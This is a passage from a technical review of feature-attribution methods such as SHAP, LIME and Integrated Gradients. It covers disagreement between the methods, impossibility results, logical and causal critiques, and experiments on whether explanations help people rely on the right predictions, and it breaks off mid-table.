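Even without a correct answer, it is possible to measure how far methods differ. Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation software. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all regarded the raw numbers from different methods as incomparable. They cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures:

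| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that two explanations have in common |
| Rank agreement | Share that are also in the same position |
| Sign agreement | Share in common that also have the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orderings of a chosen set of features |
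| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order |

They applied the measures to six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the instance. The data covered 4,937 criminal defendants scored by the COMPAS risk tool, 1,000 German credit applicants, news sentences and photographs.

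For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, which have 20 features instead of seven. On the news sentences, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, both applied to the same ready-made patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, applied to single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

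Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradients times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures amounts. Suppose a score is 2 × income + savings, and an applicant has an income of 1 and savings of 4. The slopes are 2 and 1, so income ranks first. Measured from a reference of 0, the amounts are 2 and 4, so savings rank first. Both rankings are correct, and differences in v add to the disagreement, so a low agreement score does not by itself show that a method is wrong.

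Users still have to decide what to do when explanations disagree. In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies each compared five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. They judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. When choosing between methods, they often relied on a method's theory or how recent it was (33%), on which explanation better matched their intuition (32%), or on the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). They picked Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of disagreements and gradients times input in 7%.

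Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two would try to measure faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, describes only 12 people, so it is weak evidence about the profession as a whole. The reliance on intuition is still worrying, because a model with a hidden fault should produce a surprising explanation, and someone who prefers a familiar one will discard that evidence.

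One response is to train models on which the methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control how much the methods disagree during training. That may reduce confusion for users, but agreement does not show that the methods are faithful to the model. For the loan applicant, hiding one feature at a time and taking the slope of the smooth formula agree perfectly, and both assign no contribution to collateral or the guarantor.

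### What a contribution leaves open about nearby cases

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two common inferences from contributions can be no better than guessing for a family of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The first is that a positive contribution means the feature should be raised, and the second is that a contribution of 0 means the feature has no effect. Liu and colleagues made the second kind of inference when they took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

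The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The method has efficiency, which they call completeness. It is also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each contribution depends only on that feature's own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around the instance, and the reference includes some values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart near the instance, and that follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

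The proof works by changing the model far from the instance. Suppose three lenders score applicants on savings alone, in tens of thousands of dollars, and the score follows a straight line between the points shown. The applicant has savings of 5 and the reference is 0:

| | Score at 0 | Score at 4 | Score at 5 | Score at 6 | Contribution of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
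| Lender B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.5 |
| Lender C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

With only one feature, efficiency requires its contribution to equal the score at 5 minus the score at 0. The contribution is therefore the same for lenders A and B, although saving more helps at A and hurts at B. Anyone with savings between 4 and 6 gets the same score from lender A as from lender C, but the two contributions have opposite signs. Changing the score at 0 can produce any contribution, even if the scores near the applicant stay the same.

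If a rule for reading contributions recognises every rising model at least 80% of the time, there are falling models that it recognises at most 20% of the time. Guessing "rising" 80% of the time with a weighted coin would do as well. This result covers the worst case, and such rules might work better on trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, then tested whether contributions could show in which direction a small change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

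Their remedy is to define the question and query the model directly. An applicant who wants to know whether saving more would help can have the lender score the same application with savings of 6. Testing whether a feature has any effect within a range takes more queries, but not many. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 point for each 1% change in the feature, and we want to detect an effect of 1 point somewhere within a 5% range. Such an effect must be present to some degree over at least a fifth of that range, so twelve random queries would miss it only about 7% of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%.

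The contributions are correct despite the theorem, because savings do account for a gap of +0.5 between the applicant and the reference at both A and B. The mistake is using a comparison with a distant reference to predict the effect of a small change.

Han and colleagues reached a related result by treating explanations as approximations. They showed that eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, fit a linear model to the classifier and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. Their "no free lunch" theorem compares an explanation with the best model of the same simple kind, meaning the one with the smallest worst-case error. However well the explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the best model's worst-case error. The proof finds an input where the explanation's error is that large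 and builds a neighbourhood around it.

For the loan classifier, the smallest worst-case error that a constant plus three contributions can achieve across all eight scores is 1/3. The Shapley contributions match the score exactly when none or all of the features are known, but when only income is known, they predict 2/3 instead of the true score of 0. Someone must therefore specify which inputs an explanation should cover before searching for the best one.

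Local explanations can be more informative when the user already knows something about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) measures an explanation by how much the user learns about the model from it. If the model could be any differentiable function, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative by this measure. They become informative under assumptions about the model's simplicity or robustness. The paper conjectures that only models that are already simple can have useful local explanations for every case.

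### Features that could not have changed the decision

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley explanations on logical grounds. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of the instance's values that guarantees the prediction. The loan applicant has two such sets, income with collateral and income with the guarantor, so all three features are relevant.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a small decision tree whose rule could describe a shop's mailing list. The shop sends an offer to customers who have not opted out of marketing and who own exactly one of three products. One customer has not opted out but owns none of the products, and so gets no offer. Lacking all three products is enough to explain this, so whether the customer has opted out is irrelevant. Yet if all 16 combinations of features are equally likely, not having opted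 out has a Shapley value of +0.17, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.12 for each missing product.

Relevant features can also get a contribution of 0. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example that would fit a lender checking references for employed applicants and savings for everyone else. For an employed applicant with both a good reference and savings, being employed contributes 0. It raises the chance of approval from 3/4 to 1 if only the reference is known, and lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 if only the savings are known.

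The two authors searched all 65,534 non-constant rules for four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the rules, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one instance. This figure sounds more damaging than it is, because one such instance out of 16 is enough for a rule to count. Across all the rules, this happened in 105,184 of about 1.05 million predictions, or roughly 10%, and an irrelevant feature outranked all the others in only 0.16%. Most of these rules are also arbitrary patterns that no one would expect a trained classifier to follow. Later papers from 2023 and 2024 extended the counterexamples to yes-or-no rules with any number of features and to models whose output cannot change abruptly.

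Not having opted out raises the probability of an offer from 3/16 to 3/8, so a defender of Shapley values could argue that the feature's positive sign correctly shows it was not a reason for the refusal. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that the feature plays no part in producing or reversing the refusal, and that irrelevant features sometimes outrank relevant ones with the same sign. Their reply is persuasive if the customer wants to know why no offer came, but less so if the aim is to divide the gap between this customer's score and the average among the features, because the opt-out feature does carry information about that gap.

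A later fix keeps the Shapley formula but replaces v. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. The opt-out then gets a contribution of 0, and each missing product gets 1/3. The loan contributions stay at 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 because the usual reference applicant, who has nothing, is already the worst case for each unknown feature.

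The repaired values are never negative, so they no longer show which features counted against the prediction. They can also be much harder to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) argues that any measure that respects relevance will have this problem, because deciding whether a feature is relevant is already hard for very simple kinds of classifier. Létoffé and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation, which gives SHAP a 1 when the predicted class stays the same and a 0 when it changes. On six small decision trees, this reduced the number of misleading rankings from 43 to 0, but it isn't guaranteed to prevent them for yes-or-no classifiers like the mailing list.

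The guarantee is also all or nothing, so a set that rules out nearly every way of changing the prediction counts the same as an empty one. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) list the minimal groups of features that could reverse the prediction, and give a set partial credit for each group in which it fixes at least one feature. The loan applicant has two such groups: income alone, and collateral together with the guarantor. Income therefore gets 1/2, and collateral and the guarantor get 1/4 each, with either Shapley or Banzhaf weights. For decision trees, these scores take polynomial time to compute.

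All of these logical measures avoid one objection to Shapley values but share another problem with them, because they consider every possible combination of feature values, including ones that never occur.

### Using a transparent model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin went further and argued that people should use models they can follow directly for decisions about bail, medical care or credit. Rudin reasoned that an explanation that matched a model everywhere would be the model itself, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere, and its users may not know where. Rudin also disputed the assumption that directly understandable models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features.

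Krishna and colleagues' study also gives no sign that extra complexity improved accuracy. On the COMPAS data, logistic regression was right 84% of the time, the same as the neural network and slightly better than either collection of trees. On the German credit data it scored 74%, against 70% for the neural network and 75% for the better collection of trees, but these differences mean little with only 200 test cases.

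In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) give a general reason to expect such results. Many different models often predict about equally well, so a developer can look for a simple one among them. Simple models can still be wrong or unfair, but their faults are easier to find. A model's owner can also deliberately make post-hoc explanations misleading, which further supports Rudin's side of the argument.

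Rudin's argument faces several objections. Simple models of raw pixels or words are usually much less accurate than neural networks. Auditors and rejected applicants often face a model they cannot replace. Finding the best simple model can also be a very hard search problem, although Vidal and Ferry report that general-purpose solvers for such problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. Finally, Shapley contributions can be read as exact answers to a question about averages of v, rather than as approximations. They mislead only when someone uses them as a substitute for the model.

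Rudin's argument for interpretable models is still stronger for a lender with a modest number of meaningful features. The rule "stable income, and either collateral or a guarantor" is shorter than any list of contributions and resolves every question the contributions leave open.

### What to report

A complex model that stays in use may be one of many that would have done equally well. If nearly every applicant with collateral also has a guarantor, one training run may produce a classifier that relies on collateral, and the next an equally accurate one that relies on the guarantor. A feature ranking has to change between these runs to be faithful to each classifier.

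*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) turns this into a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) when features are strongly correlated. It is probably easiest to give up completeness and report collateral and the guarantor as tied. The paper includes a template for disclosing unstable rankings. A lender could supply the evidence for it by retraining the classifier several times and counting how often each of the two features ranks higher.

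Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist covers the assumptions behind the calculation, such as the value function and the reference. Stating these assumptions does not make the contributions faithful, but it helps a reader choose a fair test. A report on the loan applicant would name the reference applicant, identify the numbers as Shapley values and add that collateral and the guarantor can replace each other. It should state this last fact separately because a reader could not infer it from the values 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

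## Trust: do contributions help people rely on the right predictions?

Feature contributions can describe a classifier faithfully without helping users judge when to follow it. Trust was one of the purposes Lipton found for explanations, and the word has several meanings.

Trust can mean confidence that a model is accurate, which a lender can check on past applications without explanations. It can also mean feeling at ease with a model because one understands it, even if the understanding has no practical use. A more demanding kind of trust is confidence that the model will serve the user's real objectives. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. People might trust its accuracy but not trust it to account for racial bias in the training data, or for its own part in over-policing some neighbourhoods. Contributions could show that a forecast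 depends mainly on past arrests, but not whether biased policing led to those arrests.

Trust can also mean willingness to let the model decide alone. That depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose two classifiers each misjudge 10 of 100 loan applications. The first errs only on applications that the loan officer would also misjudge, so the lender loses nothing by letting it decide alone. The second errs on ten that the officer would get right, so the officer's supervision is worth keeping. The contributions for one applicant don't reveal this difference, so the lender would have to compare each classifier's past errors with the officer's.

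### Appropriate reliance

Many studies only ask people whether an explanation increased their trust. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), which concerns irregular heartbeats, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP "increases trust" in the prediction. The survey did not test whether they would notice a wrong prediction. More trust is bad when the model is wrong. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy call it deceptive to raise people's trust in an inferior model.

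A better goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's correct predictions and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong prediction is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. Suppose a classifier predicts whether each of 100 loan applicants will repay, and is right about 70 of them. A loan officer accepts or overrules each prediction, and overruling a wrong one gives the right answer:

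| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted, out of 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Wrong predictions accepted, out of 30 | 10 | 15 |
| All predictions accepted | 70 | 80 |
| Right decisions by the officer | 60 + 20 = 80 | 65 + 15 = 80 |

The explanation leads the officer to accept five more correct predictions and five more wrong ones, so the number of right decisions stays the same. A study that measured only how often the officer accepts predictions would count the ten extra acceptances as a success.

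Accuracy can mislead too. If an explanation raised acceptance by ten percentage points for correct and wrong predictions alike, the officer would accept seven more correct predictions and three more wrong ones, and get 84 decisions right. The officer would be accepting more predictions from a model that is usually right, but would be no better at spotting its errors. An experiment should therefore report acceptance separately for correct and wrong predictions. It should also compare the explanation with the prediction alone, since much of the benefit of AI help may come from the prediction.

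### Experiments with the general public

Zhang and colleagues tested Shapley contributions against the prediction alone. Participants guessed whether each of 40 people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, then saw the model's prediction and chose between the two if they differed. One group saw only the prediction, another also saw the model's confidence, and another saw a bar chart of Shapley contributions. The model was right 75% of the time, and participants' own guesses a little under two-thirds of the time.

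Participants who saw the confidence score switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was high. Those who saw contributions switched about as often as those who saw only the prediction, however confident the model was. Neither the score nor the contributions significantly improved accuracy. Each of these groups had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from contributions.

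Participants used the confidence scores sensibly, but their accuracy did not improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cases on which the model was unsure were also hard for the participants, so they often had no better answer when they doubted the model.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran a much larger test. They had noticed that in earlier studies where explanations improved people's decisions, the model alone would have done better. In such studies, anything that made people defer to the model more often would have looked helpful. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time.

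They therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering questions from a law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people and had about 100 in each condition after screening. For the reviews, some participants saw highlights on the words that LIME identified as influential. For the test questions, the explanations were short written arguments.

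On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw LIME highlights were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the test questions, they raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, much as in the loan officer's table.

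Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the evidence for two answers whenever the model was unsure. People agreed less often with uncertain predictions, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. Explanations written by an expert did not significantly improve on LIME's either, so poor automatic explanations are unlikely to be the whole problem.

Replacing a model with a transparent one does not necessarily help people rely on the right predictions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Only some participants saw the model's coefficients, from which a linear model's feature contributions are mainly calculated. Compared with people given a more complex, opaque model, those who saw the coefficients of a simple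 model were better at predicting its output, but did not follow it significantly more closely on typical apartments.

A model that added $350,000 for each bathroom gave a far too high estimate for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this coefficient corrected the estimate less than people who could not. Information overload probably caused this, because the difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the apartment's unusual layout. But in an experiment that asked people for their own estimates before introducing the model, those who saw the coefficients corrected errors better.

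### Experiments with clinicians

Clinicians have expert knowledge that people recruited online usually lack, so they might make better use of explanations. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw an ordinary model's predictions in three cases and a systematically biased model's predictions in three others. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

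Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with explanations. The improvement of about two points was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations clearly did not cancel the harm, but the interval includes effects large enough to remove more than half of it.

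Three smaller studies compared clinicians' decisions without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus an explanation:

- He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses in 40 cases. The explanations were contributions from the Shapley-Taylor index, which covers pairs of features as well as single ones.
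- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. The explanations were heatmaps made with SmoothGrad.
- Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their explanations were not contributions. They compared parts of each image with parts of images from the training data.

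The table includes the results for Jabbour and colleagues' ordinary model:

| Task | No AI | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, accuracy | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Brain scans, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Insulin, average error in units | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Fetal age, average error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |

All four results are slightly better with explanations, so explanations may help a little. But the further improvement from explanations was not significant in any of the three smaller studies, and the confidence intervals for respiratory failure overlap widely. Clinicians in the smaller studies also saw the explanations last, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Clinicians could also have improved just by deferring more to the model. In the ultrasound study, the model's average error was 9.4 days,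 so the clinicians would have done better on average by always accepting its estimate.

The insulin study provides the most direct evidence about Shapley-type contributions. The clinicians' average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.18 without AI, 7.79 with the recommended dose and 8.49 with the contributions as well. In ten cases, He and colleagues secretly shuffled the contributions among the features. The benefit, which they measured by combining accuracy with confidence, then shrank or reversed, especially for junior clinicians. So the clinicians paid attention to the content of the explanations, but false explanations could mislead them.

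He and colleagues built medical knowledge into the calculation of these contributions as constraints, so that the contributions would make sense to doctors. If the model responded to a patient's blood glucose in a medically odd way, the constraints could hide this fault from a clinician who needed to see it. They may have made the explanations more plausible but less faithful to the model.

Averages can also hide large differences between people. In the ultrasound study, one participant agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants' estimates got worse. People who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more, but no factor known beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

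Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance directly. For numerical estimates, they define it as relying on the model when its estimate is closer to the truth than the participant's own, and not relying on it when its estimate is further away. Participants relied appropriately in 65.8% of estimates with the prediction alone and 69.2% with explanations, but the difference was again not significant.

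Larger and better studies could still lead to different conclusions. The review that describes the neurosurgeons rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias.

### Why explanations add so little

People may read an explanation as an argument for the prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations from a language model on 320 people, who judged incomes or students' chances of passing a course. Neither the neutral explanations nor the deliberately persuasive ones significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed the predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase in reliance across the explanation groups was on wrong predictions. Marusich and colleagues consider their results consistent with a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer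 and others, in which explanations based on features or rules often did not improve decisions beyond the prediction alone.

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a similar result for people without medical training who diagnosed skin conditions. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone reduced their accuracy by 14.6%, and adding a written explanation increased the loss to 21.1%. The wrong explanations misled physicians less. Fluent text is probably more persuasive than a bar chart of contributions, so these figures may overstate the danger of showing contributions.

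People sometimes rely on a model too little, so persuasion can't explain every disappointing result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet their accuracy after seeing its answers was only 49.8%. With explanations it was 48.8%, although their confidence had increased. By contrast, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that AI predictions raised confidence slightly, but found no evidence that explanations raised it further.

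Using contributions also takes effort. Shapley contributions add up to the gap between the starting score and the model's score, so Zhang and colleagues' bar chart contained information about the model's confidence. But participants would have had to add up the bars on each side and compare the totals, which is much harder than reading a confidence score. Lists of contributions also often include decimals, negative values and figures that do not sum to 100%, all of which health professionals find confusing, according to a review of their views, *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (2026).

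The clinicians interviewed in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) liked SHAP's bar charts because they could read them quickly. Speed helps in a busy clinic, but a quick look may not be enough to find an error. Some people don't look at explanations at all. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (2026), 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations of their schedules. Nurses who viewed them more often tended to be more satisfied, but the study did not test whether they understood the explanations.

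The most basic problem is that contributions explain a wrong prediction in the same way as a correct one. Suppose the applicant in the loan example lost their job yesterday, but the form still records a stable income. The classifier still approves the loan with the same Shapley contributions, so a loan officer can't detect the error from them alone. But an officer who knows about the job loss could see from income's large contribution that the approval may depend on an outdated entry.

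### When contributions are more likely to help

Contributions are therefore most promising when the user knows something that the model does not, or can recognise its mistakes. The book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment may be an example. When the model was wrong, people who saw LIME highlights performed 5% better than those who saw only its confidence, although overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Most people could classify these reviews correctly without help, so the model's errors may have been obvious enough to make participants more sceptical.

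Inexperienced users may also benefit. In the insulin study, showing a recommended dose together with contributions improved junior clinicians' accuracy but hardly changed that of senior clinicians. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a benefit for physicians who were not specialists in the task. But the experiment used only correct advice, so it could not show whether the explanations would have helped the physicians reject bad advice.

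Explanations can improve the user's judgement in other ways. In the skin study, physicians were no more accurate with written explanations than with the prediction alone, but their confidence better matched whether they were right. This could be valuable if it led them to seek a second opinion when they were likely to be wrong.

A lender that wants to show contributions to its loan officers could ask them to record their own judgement first, and could flag unusual applications separately. It should then test the contributions on past applications with known outcomes, including many that the classifier got wrong. Some officers should see only the prediction and its confidence, for comparison. If the contributions make officers accept more wrong predictions without a larger increase in the correct predictions they accept, the lender should leave them off the officers' screens, even if the officers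 say they like them. Applicants and auditors may still have good reasons to see them.

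## Causality and correlation

Some people study feature contributions to learn what causes an outcome. A medical researcher, for example, may train a classifier to predict a disease but care more about its causes than about the predictions. Lipton also identifies causality as a purpose of explanations, but he warns that classifiers learn only associations and that an unobserved cause could always be responsible for both associated variables.

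### Three causal questions

Suppose a lender's classifier predicts whether applicants will repay, and an analyst asks whether income matters. The analyst could mean any of these:

1. Would changing the income entry on the form change the score?
2. Would changing the applicant's actual income change the score, including through its effects on savings, debts and other features?
3. Would changing the applicant's actual income change whether they repay?

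Access to the classifier is enough to answer the first question. Answering the second also requires knowing how the features affect one another. The third question is about borrowers, and the classifier may not help answer it.

Shapley contributions under the marginal choice, which ignores relationships between known and unknown features, describe only how changing the inputs affects the classifier's output. Janzing and colleagues point out that, in the real world, the predicted attribute may itself cause the features. For example, flu causes fever, so a fever may raise a classifier's score for flu. Paracetamol would then lower the score by reducing the fever, without curing the infection.

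Researchers sometimes use the word "cause" for the effect of an input value on a classifier's decision. Biradar and colleagues define a cause as a smallest set of features whose values one could change to reverse the decision. In their example, a lender requires a credit score over 700 and a bank balance over $3,000, and rejects an applicant with a score of 750 and a balance of $2,500. The balance is the only cause of the rejection. This correctly describes the lender's rule, but it doesn't show that larger balances cause people to repay.

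### A common cause

A feature can earn a large contribution without having any effect on the outcome. Suppose that secure jobs usually come with a workplace pension, and that job security affects repayment but pensions do not:

| | Secure job | Insecure job |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | 50% | 50% |
| Share with a workplace pension | 90% | 10% |
| Share who repay, with or without a pension | 90% | 50% |

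The form has a question about pensions but none about job security. Of the applicants with a pension, 90% have secure jobs, so the share who repay is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%. Of those without one, 54% repay. A well-trained classifier learns these two numbers. The average score is 70%, so having a pension contributes +16 points and lacking one contributes −16. With only one feature, Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal, and their marginal and conditional versions give the same result.

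If the government gave everyone a workplace pension without changing their jobs, every applicant's score would rise to 86%, but the share who repay would stay at 70%.

Adding job security to the form would help, because the classifier could then predict 90% for secure jobs and 50% for insecure ones, and ignore pensions. For an applicant with a secure job and a pension, the pension's marginal contribution would fall to 0, but its conditional contribution would still be +8 points because a pension is evidence of a secure job.

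The marginal value of 0 is now also the right answer about repayment, but only because the form includes the common cause. The contributions can't show whether another common cause is missing. In Lipton's example, even the sign of the association between vaccination and flu risk may depend on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

### A chain of causes

When one feature affects another, changing a feature's value in the model's input can affect the score differently from changing the feature in the real world. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, illustrate this with bike rentals, where the season affects the temperature but the model uses only the temperature.

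Suppose the yearly average is 15°C and the model predicts 100 more rentals for each extra degree. One day in October and one in December both reach 13°C, so the prediction for each is 200 below average. October days are usually 16°C and December days 5°C. There are at least three ways to divide the −200:

| Credit for the season's effect through temperature | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
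|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to season | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Half to season | +50 | −250 | −500 | +300 |
| All to season | +100 | −300 | −1,000 | +800 |

The marginal contributions in the top row correctly describe the effect of changing the entries, since changing the date on the form has no effect if the temperature stays the same. The bottom row shows that December normally lowers the prediction by 1,000 and that unusually mild weather restored 800 of that. The middle row averages the contributions from learning the season first and from learning the temperature first.

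The data alone do not determine which row to use. In December, setting the season changes the prediction by −1,000, setting the temperature changes it by −200, and setting both also changes it by −200. These effects overlap, so a method whose contributions must sum to −200 needs a rule for dividing them.

Heskes and colleagues found the same pattern with a model trained on real rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, when the temperature was about 13°C on both days. The marginal contributions of season and temperature were almost the same on the two days, although the prediction was low for October and high for December.

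### Methods that use a causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each feature to the features it directly affects. Several methods use one to include indirect effects on the score:

| Method | What the user supplies | Change to the calculation | Axiom given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley values | A partial order of causes and effects | Counts only orderings in which known causes come first | Symmetry |
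| Causal Shapley values | A partial order, and the reason why unordered features are related | Sets known features by intervention when computing v | None for v, but dummy fails for the model |
| Shapley Flow | A complete graph | Gives credit to arrows | Efficiency across features |
| Edge interventions | A complete graph | Averages over orderings of arrows, then adds up each feature's outgoing arrows | Symmetry |

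In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) combine the restricted orderings with the conditional choice. They explained a neural network that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They required only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orderings. Across the data set, sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

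Asymmetric Shapley values give up symmetry deliberately. If one feature completely determines another, the two are equally informative and symmetry splits the credit between them, but an analyst may want to give it all to the cause. However, Heskes and colleagues show that a causal arrow with no effect can change the values. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present, and all combinations are equally common. When the model returns 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second changes their asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2, although the model and the data are the same.

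Causal Shapley values keep all the orderings and redefine v(S), before subtracting the starting score, as

the average of f(X) given do(X_S = x_S)

The "do" means setting the features in S to the instance's values. This can change the effects of those features but not their causes. Observing a mild day raises the probability that it is summer, but heating the air would not change the season. For features with no known causal order, the user must specify whether they share a hidden common cause or influence each other. The *shapr* package (2025) computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values.

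Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, avoid choosing between a cause and its effect by giving credit to the arrows. The method follows one chain of arrows at a time to the prediction, credits the resulting change to every arrow in the chain, and averages over the possible orders. For the December day, compared with an average day, the credits are:

- season → temperature: −1,000
- other weather conditions → temperature: +800
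- temperature → prediction: −200

The credits entering temperature sum to the credit leaving it, so efficiency holds at any cut through the graph between the original causes and the prediction. But the season's −1,000 and the temperature's −200 overlap, so they do not sum to −200. Listing the features is therefore not enough to give an itemised total.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, also intervene on the arrows of a causal graph, but their method's feature contributions sum to the right total. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have both a stable income and collateral. Half of all applicants have a stable income. Three-quarters of these have collateral, compared with a quarter of the rest, because a steady wage helps people buy a home. An applicant with both features scores 1 and the average score is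 3/8, so the contributions must sum to 5/8.

There are three arrows: income → collateral, income → score and collateral → score. Setting an arrow fixes only the value that passes along it, so the score can depend on a stable income while collateral still varies as it does among all applicants. The arrow into collateral must come before the one out of it, which leaves three orders:

| Order | Income → collateral | Income → score | Collateral → score |
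|---|---|---|---|
| Income → collateral, income → score, collateral → score | 0 | 3/8 | 2/8 |
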